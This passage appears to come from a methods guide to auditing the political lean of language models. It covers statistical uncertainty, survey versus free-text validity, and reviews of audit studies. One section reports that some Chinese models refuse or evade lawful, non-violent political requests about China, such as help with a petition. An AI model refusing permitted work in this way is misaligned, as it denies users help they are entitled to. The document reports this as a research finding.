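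A bootstrap can combine all three sources. It repeats the calculation many times on randomly redrawn data to see how much the result varies:

1. Draw as many items as the audit contains, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep each item's paraphrases and option orders together. If several items cover one issue, draw whole issues.
2. For each drawn item, redraw the model's answers with replacement within each option order. Skip this step for base models whose probabilities the auditor read directly.
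3. Redraw the survey respondents with their weights. Use the same redrawn people for every item from that survey and for every model.
4. Recalculate every model's score, the uniform responder's score and the differences between models.
5. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for a score or a difference is its approximate 95% interval.

The first step assumes that the items represent a larger domain. If readers only care about the exact items in the audit, the auditor can skip this step, and the interval will be narrower. It makes sense to publish both intervals. Since people choose the items partly by judgement, even the wider interval leaves out some of the uncertainty.

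Sampling also lowers scores, because random error can only add distance between two identical distributions. Suppose the public and a model both split 50% to 50% on an item. With 100 sampled answers, the model's sampled share will differ from the public's by about 4 percentage points on average, which gives an average score of 0.96 instead of 1. With 25 answers, the average score will be 0.92. The auditor should therefore sample the same number of answers from each model. A base model whose probabilities the auditor reads directly has a slight advantage over an instruction-tuned model with sampled answers. The bootstrap adds a second round of sampling error, so the auditor should check that the average bootstrap score isn't noticeably below the original score.

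### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same items, they are often both far from the public on the same ones. Comparing the models item by item removes this shared variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting these paired differences and their standard errors whenever a study compares models.

Suppose each model's item scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the audit has 100 items, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.8 across items. If the auditor treats the models as unrelated, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their averages is ±0.055. The paired calculation gives ±0.025. Separate error bars for each model can therefore mislead, because the bars of two similar models may overlap even though one reliably scores higher than the other.

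With 30 models there are 435 pairs. If all the models were truly equal, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce about 22 false differences. The simplest correction divides 5% by 435, which raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.9. In the example above, the auditor could then call two models different only if they differed by about 0.05 or more. A less strict alternative is to record the largest standardised error among all pairs in each bootstrap round and set the threshold at the value that 95% of these largest errors fall below.

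Models from the same family are not independent evidence about open-weight models in general. In the example panel, eight of the 30 models are versions of Qwen and seven are Llama models or derivatives. Counting related models separately can change whether a result is statistically significant. In Törnberg and Schimmel's test of asker cues, all six models shifted more for the conservative asker than for the progressive one. If each model were equally likely to go either way, the probability of all six going the same way would be 2 in 64, or 0.031. Two of the six came from OpenAI, and counting them as one leaves five units and raises the probability to 2 in 32, or 0.063, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

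For general claims, an auditor can resample whole model families in the bootstrap instead of single models. Assigning models to families requires judgement, especially for a model like DeepSeek's distilled Llama, so the auditor should publish the grouping.

### When two models are indistinguishable

An audit with too few items may miss a real difference between two models, so finding no difference doesn't show that they are the same. To address this, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise, to check that the method doesn't raise false alarms.

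Suppose the auditor sets the limit at 0.02. Two models are different if the corrected interval for their difference excludes zero, and practically equivalent if the whole interval lies between −0.02 and +0.02. An interval from −0.01 to +0.06 supports neither conclusion, and the honest label is "undecided". (An interval from 0.005 to 0.015 would meet both conditions, meaning that the difference is real but too small to matter.)

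With 100 items, the intervals for most pairs of unrelated models are too wide for them ever to qualify as equivalent under this limit. A quantised copy and its original could qualify, because a correlation of 0.99 between their item scores would give a margin of about ±0.011, even after the correction for 435 pairs.

Two models can also have equal scores but give different answers. Model A and the uniform responder match Republicans equally well, yet the WD between them on the example item is 0.5, as large as the gap between the uniform responder and the public. The auditor should therefore calculate the WD between two models on each item before calling their positions indistinguishable.

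A numbered ranking does not show how uncertain each rank is. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) warns that estimated rankings are most likely to be wrong when the true scores are close together, as alignment scores often are. *csranks* (2024), a software package for calculating the uncertainty of ranks, gives the example of an international mathematics test in which the United Kingdom's true rank could be from 7 to 23. Ranks near the top and bottom were more certain.

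*Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) shows how to get such ranges from corrected pairwise comparisons. If four of the 30 models score reliably higher than a given model and 18 score reliably lower, its rank is between 5 and 12. An audit can publish that range instead of a single rank and list models as tied when it can't separate them.

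## Do survey answers predict what models write and decide?

Someone who reads that a model's survey answers are closest to Democrats' will probably assume that its essays and explanations lean the same way. Test designers use the term "validity" for whether a test result supports the conclusions people draw from it. The evidence supports this conclusion for a model's average lean on American politics, but much less for any single issue. For example, a model that picks "favour" every time an auditor asks about the minimum wage may still write a balanced essay on it for a student.

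### Forced choices and free text

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) raised the problem in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, which tested models that are now old. They found 12 earlier papers that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of those papers used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the test's four options, none of which is neutral.

To test the effect of telling models to choose, the researchers gave the 62 statements and their answer options to ten models, six of them open-weight, without that instruction. Zephyr 7B and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer. Mistral 7B v0.1 gave the most, for 76% of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 63 argued both sides, 22 argued one side and only six were refusals. Forcing a choice therefore often replaced a balanced discussion with a single answer.

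They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B v0.1 to give their opinion in a longer form, such as a blog post, and to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model went from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement.

Every switch went from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in essays, so response style probably explains part of the gap. A model that tends to agree with multiple-choice statements, or to disagree in essays, would produce this pattern whatever the statements said. Disagreement is also the libertarian answer to most of the social statements, so a general shift towards disagreement would move most answers on the social scale towards the libertarian side, as happened in 69% to 85% of the switches.

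Newer models also answer differently in the two formats. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found about 70% agreement, and at that rate three or four issues in a 12-issue audit would get a different answer in free text.

Röttger and colleagues recommended tests that resemble actual use, with many wordings, and claims limited to the setting tested.

### Writing requests from real conversations

*IssueBench* applies this advice to one common use of chatbots, help with writing. The researchers started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of chatbot conversations. They kept the English messages, removed obviously irrelevant ones such as coding requests, and used GPT-4 to find those related to politics, which left about 32,100. Software grouped these by meaning into 396 clusters. The researchers discarded clusters of spam, very toxic messages and other unsuitable material, then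 took one issue, such as "the legalization of marijuana", from each of the remaining 212.

The request templates came from the same messages. GPT-4 identified about 8,700 that asked for writing help, and four graduate students replaced the issue in each with a blank. They removed phrases that favoured a side but kept the original spelling, so one template begins "write me a poeem about". This produced 3,916 different templates. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". The full set has 2,490,576 prompts (212 issues × 3,916 templates × 3 versions). The experiments used 1,000 of the templates, which gave 636,000 prompts.

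Llama 3.1 70B classified each reply as only favourable, mostly favourable, neutral or ambivalent, mostly unfavourable, only unfavourable, or a refusal. Its macro F1 score was 0.77 on 500 replies that people had labelled, and 0.78 on 900 replies from the final experiment. F1 combines the share of a category's replies that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that category that are right. Macro F1 is the average across categories, and a perfect score is 1. Most errors confused "only" with "mostly", and merging those labels raised the score on the 500 replies to 0.88. The classifier almost never mistook support for opposition, which would be the most damaging error in an audit of positions. One weakness is that Llama 3.1 70B was also among the models tested, so it classified its own replies.

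The published study covers ten models, eight of them open-weight: two Llama 3.1, three Qwen 2.5 and two OLMo 2 models, and DeepSeek V3. An earlier version covered eight models, seven of them open-weight. The researchers collected most replies in November 2024 and those from DeepSeek and Grok-3-mini in July 2025, so the results don't describe current models.

Every model had a majority stance on most of the 212 issues, but that stance was often neutral. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had a majority stance on 160 issues and was neutral on 62 of them. It usually took a side on the other 98, fewer than half of the total. Some of those are not contested, because 25 of the 212 issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and fascism.

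The models also took sides on disputed issues. GPT-4o-mini, which behaved much like the others, nearly always wrote favourably about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions. But its texts on the ethics of abortion were almost always neutral. A survey question that forced it to choose a side would not reveal this neutrality.

When the prompt specified a side, models usually complied, but their default stance still affected what they wrote. The more often a model wrote purely favourable texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote purely unfavourable ones on request (correlation −0.58).

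The researchers compared the models with voters by matching 20 of the issues to yes-or-no questions on iSideWith, a website where visitors record their political views. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20. On a scale from −1 (everyone opposed) to +1 (everyone in favour), the models differed from Democrats by an average of 0.27 and from Republicans by an average of 0.77. The website's visitors choose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of either party, and the 20 issues are only those that appeared in both sources.

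The *IssueBench* result still points in the same direction as the survey audits by Aldahoul and colleagues and by Törnberg and Schimmel. This agreement is the best support for treating a survey score as a guide to a model's overall lean in American politics. But *IssueBench* didn't also give its models a survey, so it can't show whether the models with the strongest survey lean also write the most one-sided texts.

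### When a neutral request favours one side

A writing request has to name the issue without hinting at an answer, which is difficult. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) compared requests made by inserting a phrase into a template, as in IssueBench, with complete messages written by Claude Opus 4.8 and modelled on real ones. Each method produced 2,700 prompts on six topics, including immigration, climate change and the war in Ukraine. The prompts asked for writing help, for information or for the model's opinion.

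Three people ranked sets of prompts by how likely it was that a real person had typed them. Real and generated prompts nearly tied, with average ranks of 1.25 and 1.26, while templated prompts averaged 1.53.

Using templates instead of generated prompts also changed the measured stance. Three open-weight models judged the replies on a scale from −2 to +2, where 0 is neutral. When the prompt was meant to be neutral, GPT-5.4 mini's replies were on average 0.48 from neutral with templates and 0.07 with generated prompts. The largest gap was on requests for writing help about climate change, where the lean towards urgent action was 1.56 with templates and 0.06 with generated prompts. The templates used the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which suggests that a response is needed.

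IssueBench didn't necessarily exaggerate its models' lean by the same amount. Chalkidis wrote new phrases for his templates, and climate change and Ukraine accounted for 85% of the difference. On the use of AI, the two methods gave almost the same results for neutral prompts. Generated prompts could also understate the lean by inviting more balance than real users do. Chalkidis couldn't check this against real messages because there were too few for most combinations of topic, task and viewpoint.

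A similar problem affects *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, the study of Sweden's 2026 election led by a team at Chalmers University of Technology. The researchers combined 107 propositions, 97 from three Swedish voting advice applications and ten of their own, with 77 IssueBench templates translated into Swedish. Each combination had neutral, positive and negative versions, which made 148,302 prompts across six models. Two of the models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large 2512 (also called Mistral Large 3), are open-weight.

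With the neutral prompts, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues. Most of DeepSeek's texts were purely supportive on 38 issues and most of Mistral's on 31, compared with 50 for Grok. No model wrote mostly against any proposition, although the list included leaving NATO and the European Union.

The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this. The researchers counted "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro" as a neutral prompt, although a model can follow it only by arguing in favor. A supportive essay may therefore show only that the model followed the request. The researchers had also not yet finished checking their classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, against human labels.

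Comparisons between the models are more reliable because all six received the same prompts. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), Grok averaged −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the other five averaged +0.83. On repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, Grok averaged +1.92 and the others +0.79. A habit of supporting every proposition can't explain why Grok opposed one and supported the other, so these scores are good evidence that its position is more conservative than the others'.

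The Social Democrats were the party closest to all six models, with average distances of 1.45 to 1.52, but no difference between parties was statistically significant. A small distance may also reflect a party's moderate answers more than any agreement with the model. The researchers coded each party's position as −2, −1, 1 or 2. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every issue, so it would be between 1 and 2 points from every party and closest to the one with the mildest answers.

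The title of Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), is easy to misread, since one-sided texts that cancel each other out also give a score near the middle. The researchers also note in the release that they didn't test longer conversations, in which a user's earlier messages could affect the reply.

### From a questionnaire to the ballot

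People can also ask a model to judge a specific proposal. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) used Switzerland's regular national referendums to test whether questionnaire answers predict such decisions.

He first gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire from the 2023 Swiss election and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament. The analysis used 67 policy questions with four possible answers, from "yes" to "no". All 66 models fell in a narrow region to the left of the parliament's average.

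He then asked nine leading models, including the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, to vote yes or no in 48 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. The prompts used the government's information booklets in German, French, Italian and Romansh, at three levels of detail. The main comparison used the short German summaries and measured how often each model voted as each party had recommended. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of these prompts, which left eight models.

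To compare the two tests, Barmettler ordered the six main parties from left to right and calculated the rank correlation (rho) between a party's place in that order and a model's agreement with that party. A rho of −1 means that agreement falls with every step to the right, and +1 means that it rises with every step. Rho averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums, and it was higher on the referendums for all eight models. Five of the models agreed most with a party on the left on the questionnaire, but with the centrist Die Mitte on the referendums.

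Two models voted no on almost everything, and some gave different answers in different languages.

| Model | Yes votes in German | Same vote in all four languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 94% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 83% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 81% |
| Command A | 50% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 58% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 17% | 50% |

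Grok voted no on 91% of the proposals where a yes vote was the progressive position and 94% of those where it was the conservative position. For Mistral, the figures were 78% and 88%. These votes suggest opposition to change, or a tendency to answer no, more than a position on the left or right. The share of yes votes also varied with the prompt language. Mistral voted yes on 17% of proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, though it refused 42% of the Romansh prompts. Llama voted yes on 94% of proposals in Italian.

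### Did concrete proposals make the models more centrist?

Barmettler suggests that models agree with progressive principles but become more cautious when a proposal comes with concrete trade-offs. The results fit this explanation, but others are possible.

The questionnaire had four possible answers and the referendums had two. Barmettler argues that reducing four answers to two can't reverse the order of the parties, but in general it can. On the questionnaire he coded the answers as 0, 25, 75 and 100 and calculated agreement as

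100 × (1 − average squared difference / 100²).

Suppose a model answers ten questions, and its agreement with a party is 100 minus the average gap between their answers. It disagrees mildly with a left-wing party on three questions, with a gap of 50 points each time, and completely with a right-wing party on two, with a gap of 100. Its other answers match both parties exactly. Its agreement is 85 with the left-wing party and 80 with the right-wing one. If every answer becomes a yes or a no, agreement is 70% with the left-wing party and 80% with the right-wing one, so the order reverses although the model's opinions haven't changed. Converting the Smartvote answers to yes or no and recalculating rho would show how much of the shift comes from the scale.

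The models' training data may also have included the results. Each prompt gave the title and date of the referendum, and GPT-5.4's vote matched the actual outcome in 47 of 48 cases. Barmettler compared referendums held before and after the models' release and found no significant drop in matches. But he gives figures for two models, Command A (80% before and 75% after) and Llama 4 Maverick (75% and 62.5%), and each had only eight later referendums, too few to rule out a substantial drop.

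He also argues that remembering the outcomes could not explain the shift to the centre, but it could if centrist parties won most often. A model that always voted with the winning side would then agree most with those parties and look centrist. GPT-5.4 almost always voted with the winning side, so its agreement with each party is almost the same as how often that party won. Memory is a poorer explanation for models such as Mistral, whose votes changed with the language.

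The study also found that a model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its position in the referendums (a correlation of −0.25), but it tested only eight models. With so few, a rank correlation has to be about 0.74 or stronger to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The models' questionnaire positions also varied little, which made any relationship harder to detect. The shift in rho is better supported, because it went the same way in all eight models.

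There is little direct evidence that trade-offs caused the change. The questionnaire prompts included arguments for and against each policy, while the short referendum summaries did not. But models gave the same answer at all three levels of detail, including the full booklet with arguments from both sides, on 81% to 96% of referendums. The proposals also differed between the two tests. Putting the same proposals to the same models in both formats would be a clearer test.

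The study is still a good reason not to use questionnaire answers to predict a model's vote on a specific bill, but it doesn't show that the leftward lean found in earlier audits disappears whenever a proposal is concrete.

Parliamentary votes could provide more proposals to test. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) compares models' predicted votes with verified records. Here too, a model might have memorized the result of a vote held before its training data ended.

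### An open-ended module to accompany the survey

Survey answers allow a direct comparison with the public, but they can't replace the text a user receives on a particular issue. The audit should therefore include a separate writing module.

For the 24 items in the example grid, that module could look like this:

| Type of request | Calculation | Replies per model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing help, information and opinion, with no side specified | 24 items × 3 types × 20 prompts | 1,440 |
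| Writing help for one side | 24 items × 2 sides × 10 prompts | 480 |
| Total | | 1,920 |

The 26 instruction-tuned models in the example panel would produce 49,920 replies. The choice of 60 prompts per item is a judgement. It gives a margin of error of about ±13 percentage points for a share near 50%, if the prompts are a random sample of possible wordings.

The prompts should come from real messages, with as few edits as possible. People with different political views should check that the neutral prompts don't hint at an answer. As with the survey statements, half of these prompts should name the proposal and half should name its opposite, to show whether a model tends to agree with either one.

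Three judge models can classify each reply on IssueBench's five-point scale and label refusals separately. No judge should score replies from its own model family, and the auditor should check several hundred classifications by hand. Reasoning models need a high length limit. In the Swedish study, DeepSeek returned 1,720 blank replies, nearly all because it had reached the limit.

The auditor should report the results next to the survey answers. Suppose a model chooses "favour" in 90% of its survey answers on raising the minimum wage, but 60% of its replies to neutral requests are balanced, 35% support the increase and 5% oppose it. The audit can report that the model favours the increase when it has to choose but usually writes balanced texts about it. The auditor should also count how many of the 24 items have texts that take the same side as the survey answers, take the opposite side,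 or are mostly balanced. Across the 26 models, the correlation between the survey and writing scores would show whether the survey predicts which models write more one-sided texts.

Explaining what parties propose is a different task and needs its own test. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) asked three models to explain parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections, using passages supplied to them. For Germany, the models averaged 97% when the passages were clear and 80% when they contradicted each other. The models also tended to soften the parties' language. A model could do well on this test and still have strong positions of its own.

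To test decisions, an auditor can add ballot measures that postdate the model's training data, leaving out their official titles and dates. Each measure should appear in two versions, one where a yes vote changes the current law and one where a yes vote keeps it. A model that votes no on both versions has given no usable position on that measure.

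## What have audits of many models found?

Audits that give many models the same political test usually place nearly all of them left of centre, as the Smartvote and IssueBench audits did. The models differ more on questions about particular governments, especially China's.

### An audit of 26 models

In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three online political tests to 26 models, 13 of them open-weight. The Political Compass Test gives economic and social scores. SapplyValues has 46 statements and scores economics, authority and cultural progressivism, while 8Values has 70 and scores economics, diplomacy, civil liberties and social progress.

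The researchers gave each model each test ten times, always in a new conversation and with the same prompt, which asked for an answer code and no explanation. They then submitted the answers to the tests' own scoring pages.

Each Political Compass axis runs from −10 (left or libertarian) to +10 (right or authoritarian). All 26 models had left-wing economic scores, and 25 had libertarian social scores. The other, Cohere's Command R, scored slightly authoritarian. The table shows nine of the open-weight models and, for comparison, two closed ones.

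| Model | Economic | Social | Cultural progressivism (SapplyValues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −1.4 | +0.6 | 2.7 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | −1.9 | −1.4 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K2 | −2.7 | −4.0 | 5.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −3.3 | −3.5 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | −3.7 | −3.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −3.9 | −3.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | −4.0 | −4.9 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −4.1 | −4.1 | 3.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.2 | −4.1 | 2.5 |
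| Grok 4 (closed) | −0.4 | −5.8 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | −6.5 | −7.8 | 7.4 |

A model's scores changed little from run to run. Differences between models accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation in scores, depending on the axis.

The researchers also gave seven models the tests with ten different introductory phrases, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition". Differences between the models explained more than 90% of the variation on eight of the nine axes and 73% on the SapplyValues authority axis. The choice of phrase explained at most 2%.

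### Why consistent scores can still mislead

The share of variation that model identity explains, called eta squared (η²), is

η² = variation between the models' averages / total variation.

Suppose two models score −6 and −2 on the economic axis, and each varies by about 0.2 points from phrase to phrase. Model identity then explains 99% of the variation. If a different answer format moves both models 3 points to the right, they score −3 and +1. Model identity still explains 99% of the variation, but the second model has moved from left of centre to right of centre.

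A high share therefore shows that the test separates the models consistently under the conditions the researchers varied. The ten phrases meant almost the same thing. Every prompt told the model it was answering a survey for academic research, so the experiment couldn't detect any effect of that cue. Törnberg and Schimmel found that one sentence about the asker can move a model across the midpoint of the same Political Compass Test.

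The scores of one instruction-tuned model in the audit, Llama 3 8B, depended on the method. It averaged −3.7 on economics when it wrote its answers, but scored −1.0 when the researchers took the most probable answer to each statement. Its social score moved from −3.9 to −1.3.

Stable scores can also measure something other than what their label suggests. The Political Compass social axis supposedly runs from libertarian to authoritarian, but models' scores on it correlated at only 0.03 with their SapplyValues authority scores and at about 0.7 with cultural progressivism. The economic axes of the three tests agreed much better, with correlations above 0.9.

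### Political scores and news labels

Sakhawat and colleagues then tested whether a model's political scores predicted how it rated the slant of news articles. They gave the 26 models the headline and opening of 1,063 English-language articles and had them rate each article from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). They compared these ratings with labels from Ground News, a website that combines three organisations' ratings of news outlets.

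The models' ratings were on average 0.26 points further left than the labels. Their average error was 1.9 points on far-right articles and 1.3 points on far-left ones. But the published counts imply that only three articles were labeled far left and 28 far right, so this difference is weak evidence of an asymmetry. The labels also describe whole outlets, and a far-right outlet can publish a neutral article.

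None of the political scores significantly predicted a model's errors. Cultural progressivism came closest, as a predictor of the gap between errors on far-right and far-left articles (p = 0.066), but that test depends on the same three far-left articles. With only 26 models, the study could also have missed a moderate relationship. Recognising slant in someone else's article is a different task from writing about politics, so the result provides little evidence about whether survey answers predict a model's own writing.

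### Openness, size and release date

On a cultural progressivism scale from −10 to +10, the closed models scored 4.5 and the open-weight models 2.6. Sakhawat and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻²⁴ for this difference, but they treated 110 results in each group as independent when they came from only 13 models.

The closed models averaged 4.4 and the open-weight models 2.9 (p ≈ 0.01), counting each model once and using the researchers' published averages. Seven of the 13 closed models are from OpenAI, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored the same as the closed average. Without OpenAI's eight models, the gap is still about 1.5 points but could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13). On Political Compass economics, the closed models averaged −4.1 and the open-weight models −3.3, a difference that could also be due to chance.

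An older and larger comparison, *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), tested 43 models, 30 of them open-weight, on questions from American surveys. The questions covered nine topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change, and the models were released between April 2023 and September 2024. Most leaned left or centre-left, and neither openness nor size strongly predicted their answers. If closed models do differ, their training is a more plausible cause than the decision not to publish their weights.

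The evidence conflicts on whether larger models lean further left. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Exler and colleagues that found a stronger left-libertarian lean in larger models. In the audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, Llama 3 8B and 70B had almost the same economic score (−3.7 and −3.8). GPT-5 nano was closer to the centre than GPT-5 (−3.4 and −5.4), but the mid-sized GPT-5 mini was furthest left, at −5.9. An auditor therefore can't assume that a large model leans like a small one from the same family, or that it leans further left.

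Release date is harder to study because newer models usually also differ in size and training. On economics, Grok 4 scored −0.4 and the later Grok 4.1 Fast scored +3.0, while DeepSeek went from −4.1 with V3 to −5.6 with V3.2. But only the later versions were tested with the added introductory phrases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −5.3 without them and −6.3 with them. Grok's change is too large to dismiss as an effect of the prompt, but much of DeepSeek's could come from it. These few pairs show no common direction over time.

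### Before and after instruction tuning

The evidence of a consistent effect is strongest for instruction tuning, though the measurements of base models are weak. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, and most tests placed most of the models left of centre. Five base models did not show this lean, but they answered so incoherently that Rozado called their results inconclusive. Aldahoul and colleagues also found the lean mainly after tuning, and their comparison is better evidence because it used matched pairs.

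Sakhawat and colleagues tested two such pairs, the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B. After tuning, the 70B model's economic score fell from −0.5 to −4.2, and its cultural progressivism score rose from −3.1 to +2.8. The 8B model's economic score changed little (−0.6 to −1.0). Both models became more culturally progressive but less libertarian on the Political Compass social axis. Across the audited models, progressive and libertarian scores usually rise together, which is another reason to doubt the base models' scores.

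Tuning can also change how a model treats countries. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven matched pairs of small open-weight models, three from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. They wrote 79 short scenarios about two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably and, as a reversed question, which had acted less justifiably. They also swapped the countries' order. Their main results use the 31 scenarios where models usually changed their answer to the reversed question.

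All three Western models became less favourable to China after tuning, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. Six of the seven models therefore followed the same pattern, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 12.5% of the time. A test that also uses the size of the changes gives p = 0.032.

Only Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B ended up clearly favouring China. Its base version was close to neutral, while the tuned version preferred China at odds of about 18 to 1. The results for Mistral 7B are unreliable because, in English, the tuned model put only 9% of its probability on the two answer letters and the base model put almost none there. GLM 4's base version behaved unlike the other base models and may already have been trained on instruction data. Without these two pairs, the count is four of five.

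Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. Their evidence is strong for Qwen, but they acknowledge that base models may have leanings that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude that pre-training also matters. They found in six studies that governments' control of the media influences models' output through the training data. Both stages can contribute, and an auditor who tests only the finished model can't tell how much each one did.

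### The developer's country

On the tests used by Sakhawat and colleagues, a model's political side depended little on its developer's country. All five Chinese models were in the left-libertarian quadrant. They averaged −3.1 on the economic axis, compared with −4.0 for the 19 American models.

Country differences are clearer when models describe political figures. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models, including Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models, to describe 3,991 people in up to six languages. In a new conversation, the same model rated how positively each description portrayed the person. The researchers also tagged each person with political causes, such as support for the European Union, and compared average ratings for each tag.

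Western models were relatively positive about people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. Models from Arab countries were less positive about them, and Chinese models were particularly negative about critics of the People's Republic of China. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models for an international market differed from those for domestic users.

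The study only partly supports the claim in its title. A developer's country affects the training data, the languages a model supports and the rules its developer must follow, and Buyl and colleagues could not separate these effects. Some models also answered in fewer languages than others, so comparisons between regions partly reflect language. A favourable biography is weaker evidence of a policy position than an answer about the policy itself. The models were from late 2024.

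### Chinese models on issues sensitive to their government

Audits need to record refusals (declining to discuss Taiwan), official narratives (repeating the Chinese government's account of Taiwan) and policy positions (favouring a higher minimum wage) separately. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, for example, had nearly identical scores on the Political Compass, but models from these two families behave very differently when a request involves China.

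**Refusals.** Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked ten models for help with lawful, non-violent political activity. The 216 requests came in sets of three, with one set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in a fictional country. Within each set, only the cities and the word for the government differed. Models from four Chinese developers refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about a foreign democracy and 29% of those about a fictional country. Kimi K2.6, for instance, helped plan a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in China.

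The four American models also refused requests about China more often (23%) than requests about a foreign democracy (0%), but at a much lower rate. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, refused 37% and 22% of requests on average.

The Chinese models were most reluctant to help people organise. They refused 60% of requests to mobilise others, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people even in support of the government. Research on Chinese censorship has similarly found that it focuses on preventing collective action. But the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. In a separate test, three of the four models correctly identified such criticism as involving no mobilisation 95% of the time, so confusing criticism with mobilisation doesn't explain these refusals.

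In a broader comparison, the gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18 points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.24), and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The evidence that these Chinese models treat China differently is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Chinese models refuse political requests more in general.

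Counting only explicit refusals would also understate the effect in Chinese. The models evaded 23% of political requests in Chinese and 2% in English without refusing outright, for example by referring the user to official channels.

**Willingness to write criticism.** *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) mainly measures whether models will write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. Two control tests are more useful for a political audit. In one, the researchers asked for posts based on 50 uncontroversial claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. In the other, they used 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. They put each claim into four differently worded English prompts. The table shows how often a model produced a post that kept the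 claim intact.

| Model | Uncontroversial claims | China-critical claims | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% | 78 |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% | 55 |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91% | 86% | 6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97% | 97% | 0 |

(The Llama gap is 6 rather than 5 because of rounding.) GLM 5.2 also comes from a Chinese developer, Z.ai, so not all Chinese models have a large gap.

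Moonshot's service blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before Kimi K3 could answer, and Quelle and colleagues counted these as refusals. Excluding them raises the model's answer rate from 24% to about 33%. That is still far below its 88% on uncontroversial claims, so the filter can't explain the whole gap. The blocked prompts may also have been the ones the model was least likely to answer. For the other models, the researchers couldn't tell whether the reluctance came from the weights or from a filter.

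The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has measured how often models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including the open-weight gpt-oss. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models.

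CAISI tested another open-weight model two months later with more questions and narratives, so the scores are not directly comparable with those in the first evaluation. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) reports that the model's answers agreed with an average of about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and a minimal share in Spanish and Arabic. NIST's summaries of the two evaluations don't give the number of questions, so readers can't calculate a margin of error from them.

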